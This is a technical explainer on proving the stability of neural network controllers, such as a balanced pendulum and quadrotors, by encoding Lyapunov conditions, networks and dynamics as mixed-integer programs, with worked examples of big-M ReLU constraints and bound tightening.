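# Verifying the stability of neural network controllers with mixed-integer programming

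## Neural network controllers, stability and exact verification

A neural network controller takes a machine's current state and returns the next command, such as a joint torque or a rotor's thrust. Engineers usually train one by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights over many simulated trials. The resulting controllers often work well, but the training doesn't guarantee that the machine will settle at its goal from every starting state. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) contrast such controllers with the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller that provably stabilizes linear systems.

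Mixed-integer programming can provide the same kind of proof for networks built from piecewise-linear units. It treats stability as an optimisation problem, in which a solver searches a whole region of states for the one that most violates a stability condition. The solver either returns a violating state or proves that the region contains none.

### A pendulum held upright

Take a rigid pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Two numbers make up its state x: the angle θ, measured from the hanging position, and the angular velocity. The input u is the motor's torque. In discrete time the controller acts at regular instants, and a function f, the dynamics, gives the next state from the present state and input:

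x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t)).

Here the controller π is a neural network. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the closed loop, the system together with its controller, in which each state determines the next. A trajectory is a sequence of states the closed loop passes through. The pendulum has two state variables, while a quadrotor flying in three dimensions has twelve, for its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change.

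The equilibrium x* is the goal state, at which the closed loop stays once it is there: f(x*, π(x*)) = x*. For the pendulum it is θ = 180° with zero velocity. That alone is worth little, since a pencil balanced on its tip is also at an equilibrium. What matters is the behaviour of the states nearby, and Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, give the usual definitions for discrete time:

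- The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if trajectories that start close stay close. For every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that a trajectory starting within δ of x* never gets as far as ε from it.
- It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to x*.
- It is geometrically stable if, from close enough, the distance to x* after t steps is at most α·r^t times the initial distance, for some constants α > 1 and r between 0 and 1.

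The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. It can have a sharp boundary, as in the one-dimensional system x(t+1) = ½x(t) + ½x(t)³, which has an equilibrium at 0. From 0.9 the state moves to about 0.81, then 0.68, then 0.49, and on towards zero. From 1.1 it moves to about 1.22, then 1.51, and grows without limit. The region of attraction is the open interval from −1 to 1, but testing only starting states up to 0.9 would not show where it ends.

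### Why a falling function proves convergence

Simulating trajectories cannot prove that a controller is stable, because there are infinitely many starting states and each trajectory goes on forever. A method older than neural networks avoids this problem. Tedrake (2024) introduces it in *Underactuated Robotics* with a pendulum that has friction and no motor. The pendulum's equation of motion has no convenient closed-form solution, but its total energy is easy to write down. The energy changes at the rate −b times the squared angular velocity, where b is the damping, so it never rises. This shows, without computing the pendulum's path, that it must end up at rest (almost always at the bottom).

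Mechanical energy will not do for the upright pendulum, since the potential energy is highest exactly at the goal. Some other function has to take its place, one with its lowest point at the equilibrium. A Lyapunov function is a function V of the state that satisfies three conditions:

V(x*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other state x,

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every other state x.

The last of these is the decrease condition, which authors usually state with a margin. A candidate is a proposed V that nobody has yet verified.

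The three conditions force convergence if V and the closed loop are continuous and the trajectory stays inside a closed and bounded region where the conditions hold. Along the trajectory, V falls at each step and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the whole trajectory would lie in the part of the region where V is at least L, which does not contain the equilibrium. The drop in V from one step to the next is continuous and positive over that part, so it has a smallest value d > 0. V would then fall by at least d at every step and eventually pass below L, a contradiction. Hence L is zero, and since V is zero only at x*, the trajectory converges to x*.

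The argument reduces a claim about infinitely long trajectories to a claim about single steps from each state. In the one-dimensional example, V(x) = |x| works. One step multiplies it by ½(1 + x²), which is less than 1 exactly when x lies between −1 and 1, so this recovers the whole region of attraction without simulation.

If a candidate V satisfies the conditions, the equilibrium is stable, but the closed loop may still be stable when V fails them, and another function may prove it.

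The proof also assumed that the trajectory stays inside the region, and this needs care. A verified region, the set over which somebody has proved the conditions, is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each state. A pendulum near the edge of its box and swinging outwards can leave the box at the next step even while V falls, and outside the box nothing is known. As Dai and colleagues point out, the verified box is therefore not itself a region of attraction. The safe set is a sublevel set, all states at which V is at most some number ρ:

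S = {x : V(x) ≤ ρ}.

Since V falls at every step, a trajectory that starts in S keeps V below ρ. But in discrete time a step is a jump, so it might land outside the box at a state where V is also small. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, rule this out by choosing ρ smaller than every value of V on the band of states around the verified region that one step could reach. A trajectory in S therefore cannot enter the band, so it remains in S, and the convergence argument applies to all of S.

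### Piecewise-linear networks and mixed-integer programs

The conditions have to hold at every state in a region, and whether a computer can check that depends on the form of the functions. The most common unit in neural networks is the ReLU, max(0, y), where y is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. The unit is off when y is negative, and outputs zero. Otherwise it is on, and outputs y. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, each layer is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the whole network. The network is therefore piecewise linear (strictly, piecewise affine, because of the constants). Networks of leaky ReLUs, max(y, cy) with 0 ≤ c < 1, are piecewise linear in the same sense.

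The surfaces at which units switch divide the state space into convex regions with flat sides, and within each region a single linear formula gives the output. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) give a small example, a candidate Lyapunov function with eight ReLUs for a system with two states. Of the 2^8 = 256 conceivable on-off combinations of the eight units, 16 occur in the box they study. The candidate violated a stability condition in ten of the 16 corresponding regions.

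Suppose now that the dynamics f, the controller π and the function V are all piecewise linear. Then so is

V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x),

the violation of the decrease condition at x. A positive value means that the state fails the condition, and such a state is a counterexample. Within one region the largest violation is easy to find, because it is the maximum of a linear function over a shape with flat sides. The obstacle is the number of regions, which, as Chen and colleagues note, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

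With a mixed-integer program (MIP), the regions do not have to be listed beforehand. A MIP is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any value in a range. It is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) if the objective and constraints are all linear, and a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP) if the objective is quadratic. A ReLU whose input can have either sign over the box is called an undecided neuron. Each undecided neuron gets a binary variable, 1 for on and 0 for off, and a few linear constraints that tie its output to its mode. The state x is also a variable and can take any value in the box. The solver maximises the violation over x and all the modes together, and discards large groups of modes at once when a bound shows that none of them can contain the maximum.

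A positive maximum comes with the state that attains it, the worst counterexample in the box. At the equilibrium the violation is exactly zero, so the maximum can never be lower than that, and a maximum of zero is the result to hope for. (The margin in the decrease condition takes care of the difference between "no rise" and "a fall".)

### Sampling, bounding and exact verification

Another way to check stability is to evaluate the violation at many states, which is quick for the pendulum but impractical for the quadrotor. With 100 points along each axis, a grid has 10^4 points for the pendulum's two state variables and 10^24 for the quadrotor's twelve. At a billion evaluations per second, the quadrotor grid would take about 32 million years.

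Checking every point on a grid still leaves gaps between the points. For their pendulum, Dai and colleagues verified a box covering a full turn in angle and velocities from −5 to 5 radians per second. With 100 grid points per axis, neighbouring points in that box are 3.6° apart in angle and 0.1 radians per second apart in velocity. Three ReLUs can form a tent-shaped bump that is zero outside an arbitrarily narrow interval, so a network can contain a violation that fits entirely between two neighbouring points.

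A bound on how fast the violation can change would extend the check to the states between samples. If the violation changes by at most K per unit of distance, and every state is within h of a sample, then a violation below −K·h at every sample proves the condition everywhere. But the violation approaches zero at the equilibrium, so no fixed spacing is fine enough near it.

Searching for counterexamples with gradients is better than sampling states blindly. Ledesma Martin and Pauli start from random states and follow the gradient towards larger violations, which finds counterexamples quickly during training. Any counterexample found this way is genuine, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist, so they still verify the whole domain after the training loss has reached zero on all samples. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer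 Programming*, describe a similar problem with image classifiers, where several defences against manipulated images looked successful under the attacks known at the time and then failed against new ones.

Another family of methods computes an upper bound on the true maximum by solving a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the original allows and more. If the relaxed problem has no positive violation, neither does the original. These methods are sound, meaning that they never pass a false claim, but they may fail to settle a true one. For example, x − max(0, x) is never positive for x between −1 and 1, because it equals x when x is negative and zero otherwise. Interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, puts x between −1 and 1 and max(0, x) between 0 and 1, so it puts the difference between −2 and 1. The upper bound of 1 is correct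 but too loose to prove the claim, because it pairs x = 1 with max(0, x) = 0, a combination that never occurs.

Considering the ReLU's two modes separately settles the problem. The difference equals x, which is at most zero, when the unit is off, and it is zero when the unit is on. Binary variables let a mixed-integer programming solver make the same split for every undecided neuron in a network. A verifier is complete if it settles every claim given enough time, and exact if it is also sound. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic, can also give exact answers.

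The time needed for complete verification can be a serious limitation. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version of the verification problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all instances, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit leaves some questions open, as an incomplete one does, though a longer limit will resolve more of them.

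Using a mixed-integer program does not by itself make a check exact either. Ledesma Martin and Pauli encode their networks exactly but enclose the nonlinear dynamics between linear upper and lower bounds, so their program returns an upper bound on the violation. A negative bound proves that there is no violation, but a positive one may come from slack in the linear bounds. Dai and colleagues keep the program exact by using a neural network for the dynamics as well, so their proof applies to that network, which only approximates the physical machine.

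### From image classifiers to controllers

The method came to control from image recognition. Tjeng and colleagues asked whether any small change to the pixels of an image could change the label that a classifier gives it, and they posed the question as a MILP for each image. Other groups had already used such programs on neural networks, but Tjeng and colleagues used tighter constraints and better bounds on the input of each unit, which made the solver fast enough for networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits, with changes of at most 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, they found an image that the classifier got wrong for 4.38% of the test samples and proved robustness for all the others. The solver could handle such large networks partly because, over such small changes, a large fraction of the units were provably always on or always off. A stability check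 has to cover a whole box of states, so it can rely far less on units being fixed in this way.

In 2020 two groups applied the idea to Lyapunov conditions. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example guided synthesis of neural network Lyapunov functions for piecewise linear systems*, trained a network as the Lyapunov function and used a MILP to compute its largest violation. Chen and colleagues searched for quadratic and piecewise quadratic Lyapunov functions for systems under a given ReLU controller. A year later Dai, Landry and colleagues, joined by Lujie Yang, trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together, which to their knowledge nobody had done before for a neural network controller. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark on the Lyapunov stability of a neural network controller, in which a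 small ReLU network represents the dynamics of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane.

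## Stating the stability condition and the region it covers

To hand the Lyapunov conditions to a solver, an engineer has to fix a region to search and remove the strict inequalities, since a mixed-integer solver accepts "at least" and "at most" but not "more than". Dai and colleagues choose a box B around the equilibrium and ask for slightly more than the original conditions at every state in it. With x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) for the next state, they require

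V(x) ≥ a·|R(x − x*)|,

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −εV(x).

The bars denote the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The matrix R has full column rank, so R(x − x*) is zero only at the equilibrium. The constants a and ε are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. The construction of V guarantees the remaining condition, V(x*) = 0.

### Two maximisation problems

Each requirement has a violation, and verification consists of maximising the two violations over the box:

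positivity: maximise a·|R(x − x*)| − V(x) over x in B,

decrease: maximise V(x⁺) − V(x) + εV(x) over x in B.

V meets the requirements everywhere in B if both maxima are zero, which is the value both objectives take at x*. The positivity problem involves only V. The decrease problem is larger because it also contains the dynamics, the controller and a second copy of V, evaluated at the next state.

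The stronger positivity requirement doesn't rule out any usable candidate. If a piecewise-linear V is positive away from x*, the ratio of V(x) to a·|R(x − x*)| has a positive minimum, and dividing V by that minimum gives a function that meets the requirement. The division doesn't affect the decrease condition, because every term in it scales with V.

The margin ε sets a guaranteed minimum rate at which V decreases. The decrease condition is equivalent to V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − ε)V(x), so as long as the trajectory stays in B, V after t steps is at most (1 − ε)^t times its initial value. V is therefore guaranteed to fall below a tenth of its initial value within 22 steps if ε = 0.1, and within 230 steps if ε = 0.01. For a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds, these limits are 1.1 and 11.5 seconds.

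The state's rate of approach to the goal x* depends on the form of V. A piecewise-linear V lies between two multiples of the distance to x*, so the bound on the distance is also multiplied by 1 − ε at each step, which is geometric stability. A quadratic V grows with the square of the distance, so the factor becomes √(1 − ε), or about 0.95 for ε = 0.1.

A larger ε makes the condition harder to satisfy. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where one step multiplies V(x) = |x| by ½(1 + x²), the condition holds only where x² ≤ 1 − 2ε. The interval shrinks from (−1, 1) to about [−0.89, 0.89] with ε = 0.1 and to about [−0.45, 0.45] with ε = 0.4. For any ε above one half, only the equilibrium satisfies the condition.

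### Choosing the candidate

The form of V decides whether the positivity problem is needed at all, and whether the solver faces a linear or a quadratic program. These are common choices, written for an equilibrium at the origin, with b a small positive number:

| Candidate | V(x) | Positivity | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | xᵀPx | built in | MIQP |
| Network plus 1-norm | φ(x) − φ(0) + \|Rx\| | needs a check | MILP |
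| Rectified network plus 1-norm | max(0, φ(x) − φ(0)) + b\|x\| | built in | MILP |
| Input-convex network | max(0, h(x) − h(0)) + b\|x\| | built in | MILP |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz network | half the squared length of G(x) − G(0) | built in | MIQP |
| Monotonic network | nested sums of increasing functions | built in | MILP |

The oldest type of Lyapunov function is the quadratic V(x) = xᵀPx, which is positive away from the origin whenever the matrix P is positive definite. P can be computed with linear control theory. *Underapproximating Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2024) linearises the system as x⁺ ≈ Ax, picks a positive definite Q and solves AᵀPA − P = −Q. For the linearised system, V then falls by exactly xᵀQx at each step. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) instead learn P in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. They write it as a small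 positive multiple of the identity plus RᵀR, which is positive definite whatever values training gives to R.

Quadratics always have ellipsoidal sublevel sets, which may fit the true region of attraction badly. They also make the decrease violation a difference of two quadratic functions, so the program is generally nonconvex. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that this usually lengthens verification.

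A ReLU network φ can take more shapes and keeps the program linear. Subtracting its value at the equilibrium makes V(x*) = 0, but the result usually goes negative close by. The equilibrium almost always lies inside one of the network's linear regions and not on a border between two, so near x* the network is a single linear function. A linear function that is zero at x* and rises in one direction must fall in the opposite direction. (If its slope happens to be zero, V is flat around x*, which fails too.)

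The 1-norm term fixes this by putting a kink at the equilibrium. Suppose in one dimension the network has slope 0.3 near zero, so 0.3x is negative on the left. Adding |x| gives 1.3x on the right and 0.7|x| on the left, so V is positive on both sides. Dai and colleagues train R along with the network, in a form that always has full rank. But a sufficiently large R guarantees positivity only near x*. Further out, the network may fall faster than the norm rises, so the positivity problem still has to be solved.

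Passing the network part through one more ReLU before adding the norm removes that check, because V is then always at least b|x|. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test this form alongside input-convex networks, in which the weights between layers are nonnegative so that the output is a convex function of the state. The input-convex candidates are positive because they use the same ReLU and norm. Their convexity makes every sublevel set convex and therefore in one piece, which matters for the region of attraction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also test a version with a squared norm, which turns the MILP into an MIQP.

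Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks are positive for a different reason. The inner network G has one output per state variable, and its layers keep the distance between G(x) and G(x′) between μ and ν times the distance between x and x′. Two different states therefore never have the same output, and V lies between μ²/2 and ν²/2 times the squared distance to the equilibrium. The set V ≤ ρ contains a ball of radius √(2ρ)/ν and fits inside one of radius √(2ρ)/μ. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the values used in the main experiments, the outer ball is four times as wide as the inner one, which limits how elongated the certified region can be.

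*Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) makes V positive away from the equilibrium without using a quadratic. Each unit in the first layer is zero on one side of a plane through the origin and increases on the other, and the planes are oriented so that every state except the origin lies on the increasing side of at least one. V therefore increases along every ray from the equilibrium, so its sublevel sets are also connected.

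### The trouble at the equilibrium

The condition is difficult to verify at x* for any choice of candidate, because the required decrease, εV(x), and the violation both shrink to zero as x approaches x*. A solver that works with rounded numbers cannot tell a maximum violation of zero from one slightly above it. Researchers either accept a small positive maximum or leave a small ball around x* out of the search.

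Dai and colleagues accept a maximum violation on the order of 10⁻⁶. If the violation of the decrease condition is at most δ everywhere, then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − ε)V(x) + δ, and applying this repeatedly bounds V by about δ/ε in the long run. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01, the bound is 10⁻⁴, so strictly, a result within this tolerance guarantees convergence only to a small neighbourhood of x*. If the program is piecewise linear throughout, a failure close to x* is hard to miss, because the violation there grows in proportion to the distance from x* along each ray and is therefore larger further out.

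This is no help when the program encloses nonlinear dynamics between linear bounds. The bounds usually leave some slack even at x*, where the required decrease has vanished, so the program reports a possible violation however good the controller is. The usual answer is to exclude a ball. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, worked out what a proof with such a hole in it is worth. They call V and π ε-stable in a region if

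- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every state of the region outside the ball, and
- V(x⁺) < V(x) − ζ at every such state, for one fixed ζ > 0.

The ε in the name is the radius of the ball and is unrelated to the margin, so r denotes the radius below. The ball is really a small box in which every state variable is within r of its goal value.

Their theorem applies to trajectories that start in a sublevel set from which no step leads out of the region. Its first part states that such a trajectory enters the ball after finitely many steps. Outside the ball, V decreases by at least ζ per step, so if the trajectory stayed outside for V(x(0))/ζ steps, V would drop to zero or below, which would violate the second condition. With V = 5 at the start and ζ = 0.01, the state reaches the ball within 500 steps.

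The definition allows the trajectory to leave the ball again at the next step. To limit how far it goes, Wu and colleagues assume that the dynamics, V and π are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a constant times the change in their inputs. They also assume that the controller's output at x* differs from the input that holds the machine there by at most a fixed multiple of r. Then there is a constant k such that, for small enough r, the trajectory eventually stays where V ≤ k·r and returns to the ball infinitely often. Reducing r can make this final neighbourhood as small as desired, but each size needs its own verification.

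The theorem does not prove that x* is asymptotically stable, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli also point out. Take the closed loop x⁺ = 2x with the result clipped to [−0.05, 0.05], and let x* = 0, V(x) = |x| and r = 0.1. Every state outside the ball moves to 0.05 or −0.05, so V falls by at least 0.05 and all three conditions hold. But nonzero states near zero move away from it. A state at 0.001 doubles at each step until it is clipped to 0.05, where it stays.

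The size of the ball matters more than the published percentages suggest. Wu and colleagues use r = 0.1 in all four of their test problems and describe the ball for the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, as 0.01% of the verified region. The region extends to 1.0 in each of four state variables, so the ball reaches a tenth of the way to the edge, and the 0.01% comes from raising that tenth to the fourth power. The ball includes pole angles of up to 0.1 radians, or nearly 6°.

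A separate proof can cover the ball around the origin that the stability condition excludes. *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (2016) combines a large sublevel set with a small invariant set around the origin, which no trajectory leaves and which has its own Lyapunov function. The large set's function guarantees that the state enters the small set, and the local function guarantees that it then converges to the origin. *SCORE* (2026), which treats continuous time, also relies on a local analysis for an inner sublevel set. The quadratic Lyapunov function from the linearised system is a natural choice for the local function, but the invariant set it certifies must contain the whole excluded ball.

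### From the verified box to a region of attraction

A trajectory can leave the verified box, so the box is not yet a region of attraction. In Wu and colleagues' pendulum test, the box covers angles up to 12 radians and angular velocities up to 12 radians per second, and each step lasts 0.05 seconds. From the corner where both equal 12, the angle at the next step is 12.6 radians, which is outside the box, whatever torque the controller applies.

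Dai and colleagues therefore look for the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box. V must not drop below the set's level anywhere on the boundary ∂B, so the level is

ρ = min V(x) over x in ∂B.

Finding ρ is another mixed-integer program, with one extra binary variable for each face of the box. If V is quadratic, we can compute ρ without a solver. When the box allows each state variable xᵢ to range from −dᵢ to dᵢ, ρ is the smallest value of dᵢ² / (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ over all i.

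In continuous time this level is enough, because a trajectory must cross the boundary to leave the box, and V would have to rise to ρ first. In discrete time a state can jump over the boundary. Wu and colleagues describe a state x in the box with V(x) < ρ. Its next state y lies outside the box with V(y) < V(x), and from y, V rises above ρ. They conclude that the boundary minimum is not sufficient, and Yang and colleagues also object that Dai's set is not guaranteed to be invariant.

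The objection is correct for the sublevel set as a whole, but not for the part of it around the equilibrium. Let C be the set of states in B that a continuous path joins to x* without leaving B and without V reaching ρ on the way. If V and the closed loop are continuous and the decrease condition holds on B, no trajectory leaves C:

1. One step of the closed loop carries C to a set C⁺. A continuous map turns paths into paths, so C⁺ is also in one piece, and it contains x*, which the closed loop leaves in place.
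2. V does not rise in a step from a state in B, so V is below ρ everywhere on C⁺.
3. On the boundary of B, V is at least ρ, so C⁺ does not touch the boundary.
4. A set that is in one piece, contains x* and does not touch the boundary lies entirely inside B. Every state in C⁺ is therefore joined to x* by a path inside B on which V stays below ρ, which means that it belongs to C.

A trajectory that starts in C therefore stays there, V shrinks by the factor 1 − ε at each step, and the state converges to x*. The state in Wu's example must lie in a separate valley of V, so that every continuous path from it to the equilibrium passes through a point where V is at least ρ.

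Such valleys cannot exist when the candidate is a quadratic or an input-convex, Polyak-Łojasiewicz or monotonic network, because the set V < ρ is then connected over the whole state space and lies entirely inside the box. Any next state with V below ρ is therefore also inside the box, even if the closed loop is discontinuous. For a general network plus a 1-norm, such valleys can exist, so the user has to establish that a given starting state belongs to C. It is sufficient to check that V stays below ρ along the straight line from that state to x*.

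Wu and colleagues avoid the question by keeping ρ below every value of V on a ring of states around the box, a method that Ledesma Martin and Pauli later adopted. For a box that extends to γ in every state variable, they compute a number Γ such that every next state lies within Γ. The ring consists of all states between γ and Γ. This method requires neither continuity nor connectedness, except that steps from inside an excluded ball need a separate bound, which they get from the Lipschitz constants.

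The drawback is a lower level, because the ring includes much more than the boundary. For the pendulum, the formula for Γ assumes that gravity, friction and the full torque of 6 newton-metres all act in the same direction, which gives a velocity change of up to 10.6 radians per second in one step. The ring therefore runs from 12 to about 22.6, and a single dip in V anywhere in it lowers ρ for the whole certified set.

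Yang and colleagues include the sublevel set in the stability condition. Every state in the box must either have V(x) ≥ ρ, or satisfy the decrease condition and have its next state in the box. The certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ, and it can extend to the sides of the box. Their example is the closed loop x⁺ = 0.9x in two variables, on the square from −1 to 1, with V the squared distance to the origin. Their condition certifies the whole square, while setting ρ to the minimum of V on the boundary certifies only the inscribed disc, which is 79% of the area.

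This condition also applies only inside the certified region, so V need not decrease elsewhere, where a decrease would bring no benefit. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a verifier that propagates bounds through networks, describes checking the whole box as typically too conservative and likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists. Yang and colleagues add that mixed-integer solvers do not directly handle a region that depends on V. This is a small obstacle when V is piecewise linear, because V(x) is already a variable in the program and V(x) ≤ ρ is just one more linear constraint. Two further programs per state variable can check that the next state stays within its limits. However, the user must choose ρ beforehand or find the largest workable value by repeated bisection.

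The certified region can be much smaller than the box. For the pendulum, Wu and colleagues' certified sets average 61 units of area in a box of 576, about 11%. For the cart-pole, they average 0.021 in a box of volume 16, or 0.13%, whereas a ball touching every side of the box would fill 31%. Ledesma Martin and Pauli certify a larger region by enlarging the box after training. Without changing the networks, they verify one more ring of states at a time until a ring fails, then recompute the level. With Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks on the same pendulum, this increased the average certified area from 132 to 821.

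## Encoding the networks and the dynamics as mixed-integer constraints

A mixed-integer solver accepts only linear constraints, so an engineer has to rewrite the two maximisation problems in that form. The weighted sums inside the networks are already linear. One pattern of four linear constraints and a binary variable encodes all the nonlinear parts: the ReLUs, the absolute values in the 1-norm and the actuator limits.

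### One ReLU

Let y be the input of a ReLU and w = max(0, y) its output. Suppose that over the region of interest y always lies between a lower bound L < 0 and an upper bound U > 0. The big-M encoding adds a binary variable β and requires

w ≥ 0,

w ≥ y,

w ≤ Uβ,

w ≤ y − L(1 − β).

With β = 1 the last constraint becomes w ≤ y, which together with w ≥ y gives w = y. Since w cannot be negative, this is possible only if y ≥ 0. The third constraint becomes w ≤ U, which holds anyway.

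With β = 0, the third constraint becomes w ≤ 0, so w = 0, and w ≥ y then requires y ≤ 0. The last constraint becomes 0 ≤ y − L, which always holds. At y = 0, both values of β work and both give w = 0. The constraints therefore admit exactly the pairs (y, w) on the graph of the ReLU. The "M" is the traditional name for a constant large enough to switch a constraint off, and U and −L serve as these constants here.

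The bounds must hold at every state being checked. Suppose y reaches 3 at some states but the program uses U = 1. Then w ≥ y and w ≤ 1 together exclude every state with y above 1, and the solver would miss any counterexample among them. Choosing a huge constant doesn't guarantee a valid bound. As Wu and colleagues point out, multiplying a Lyapunov function by any number above 1 gives another Lyapunov function, so the values inside the network have no limit known in advance. Bounds wider than necessary keep the encoding correct but make the program harder to solve.

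### Leaky ReLUs, absolute values and actuator limits

For a leaky ReLU, w = max(y, cy), the constraints are

w ≥ y,

w ≥ cy,

w ≤ cy + (1 − c)Uβ,

w ≤ y − (1 − c)L(1 − β).

The constraints give w = y when β = 1 and w = cy when β = 0. Setting c = 0 recovers the ordinary ReLU. Setting c = −1 turns max(y, cy) into the absolute value |y|, and the same check shows that the constraints are still correct. The term |R(x − x*)| in the Lyapunov function therefore needs one binary variable for each entry of R(x − x*).

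Actuators have limits, so the controller's output passes through a clamp, which replaces anything below the lowest permitted input u_min by u_min and anything above the highest, u_max, by u_max. Dai and colleagues write the clamp with two ReLUs:

clamp(y) = u_max − max(0, u_max − (max(0, y − u_min) + u_min)).

The inner ReLU enforces the lower limit and the outer ReLU enforces the upper limit. For example, if a motor is limited to torques from −6 to 6 and the network outputs 7.5, the inner part gives 13.5 − 6 = 7.5, the outer ReLU gives max(0, −1.5) = 0, and the result is 6 − 0 = 6. If the network outputs −8, the inner part gives −6, the outer ReLU gives 12, and the result is 6 − 12 = −6.

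### Chaining the pieces

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, call a function MILP-representable if linear constraints, with some additional continuous and binary variables, describe its graph exactly. ReLU networks, piecewise-affine functions, and the control law of a model predictive controller (MPC) with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost all qualify. The composition of two MILP-representable functions is also MILP-representable, because the program can keep both sets of constraints and use the output variables of one function as the input variables of the other.

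This is how the whole closed loop gets into one program. With φ for the controller network and u* for the input that holds the machine at the equilibrium, the decrease problem is to maximise v⁺ − (1 − ε)v subject to

x in B,

u = clamp(φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*),

x⁺ = f(x, u),

v = V(x),

v⁺ = V(x⁺).

Each line represents a group of linear constraints. The values φ(x*) and u* are constants, and subtracting φ(x*) guarantees that the controller outputs u* at the equilibrium.

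The two copies of the Lyapunov network, one for v and one for v⁺, have the same weights but separate variables, because x and x⁺ usually lie in different linear regions of the network. They also need different bounds, since x⁺ can lie outside the box.

The binary variables in the decrease problem can be counted from the layer sizes that Dai and colleagues report, such as (8, 4, 4) for the pendulum's Lyapunov network. The counts below assume that the matrix R is square and that no neuron has a known sign.

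| Part of the program | Pendulum | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller network | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Actuator limits | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Dynamics network | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| V at the present state | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| V at the next state | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 88 | 148 |

About two thirds of the binary variables encode the Lyapunov function V, and removing a neuron from it eliminates two of them. A quadratic V needs none of these variables because it appears only in the objective. Chen and colleagues use binary variables only for the controller and the dynamics, though their objective is nonconvex.

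### Computing the bounds

Each ReLU needs its own L and U, and the usual procedure computes them layer by layer, starting from the limits of the box. Dai and colleagues list three methods.

Interval arithmetic requires the least computation, about as much as evaluating the network twice. To find the largest value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. But, as in the earlier example, it ignores how the inputs depend on one another.

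Linear programs partly account for that dependence. To bound a neuron, the solver maximises and minimises its input subject to the constraints of all earlier layers, but with every β allowed any value between 0 and 1. This takes two linear programs per neuron, or up to 296 for the 3D quadrotor in the table. Keeping each β binary gives the exact range, but the linear programs become mixed-integer programs, each a smaller version of the problem that the bounds were meant to make easier. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid bound.

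A small example shows how the three differ. Let x range from −1 to 1, let p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, x − ½), and suppose a neuron in the next layer receives p − 2q plus a constant. The true value of p − 2q rises from 0 at x = 0 to ½ at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1.

| Method | Upper bound on p − 2q | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | p = 1 and q = 0, which never occur together |
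| Linear program | 0.75 | at x = ½, where the relaxed p can reach 0.75 |
| Mixed-integer program | 0.5 | the true maximum |

The difference can determine whether the neuron needs a binary variable. With a constant of −0.8, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.2 on the neuron's input, so the neuron could still be on or off. The linear program gives −0.05, which proves that the neuron is always off, so w = 0 replaces its four constraints and its binary variable β. With a constant of −0.6, only the mixed-integer program can prove that the neuron is always off. Similarly, a neuron with L ≥ 0 is always on, so its constraints and β are replaced by w = y.

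Tight bounds also help with the neurons that remain undecided. If β can take any value between 0 and 1, the big-M constraints allow w to lie anywhere between the ReLU and the straight line from (L, 0) to (U, U). At y = 0, where the true output is 0, that line has height −LU/(U − L), which is 0.5 for bounds of −1 and 1, and 5 for bounds of −10 and 10. Solvers use this relaxation to rule out whole groups of modes, and the more it overestimates the outputs, the fewer groups they can rule out.

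Loose bounds in one layer also loosen the bounds in every later layer. Tjeng and colleagues therefore tighten bounds progressively. For each neuron, they run the fastest method first and move to a slower one only if the sign of the neuron's input is still undetermined. This limits the slower methods to neurons where they could still remove a binary variable or strengthen a constraint.

Depth matters more for a controller than the size of its networks suggests. In the pendulum program, the path from x to V(x) passes through three ReLU layers, while the path to V(x⁺) passes through nine: two in the controller, two in the clamp, two in the dynamics network and three in the Lyapunov network. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, make the same point about problems that span several time steps, where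 bounds must pass through each step in turn. The clamp helps somewhat because it keeps the input to the dynamics within the actuator limits, however loose the bounds inside the controller are.

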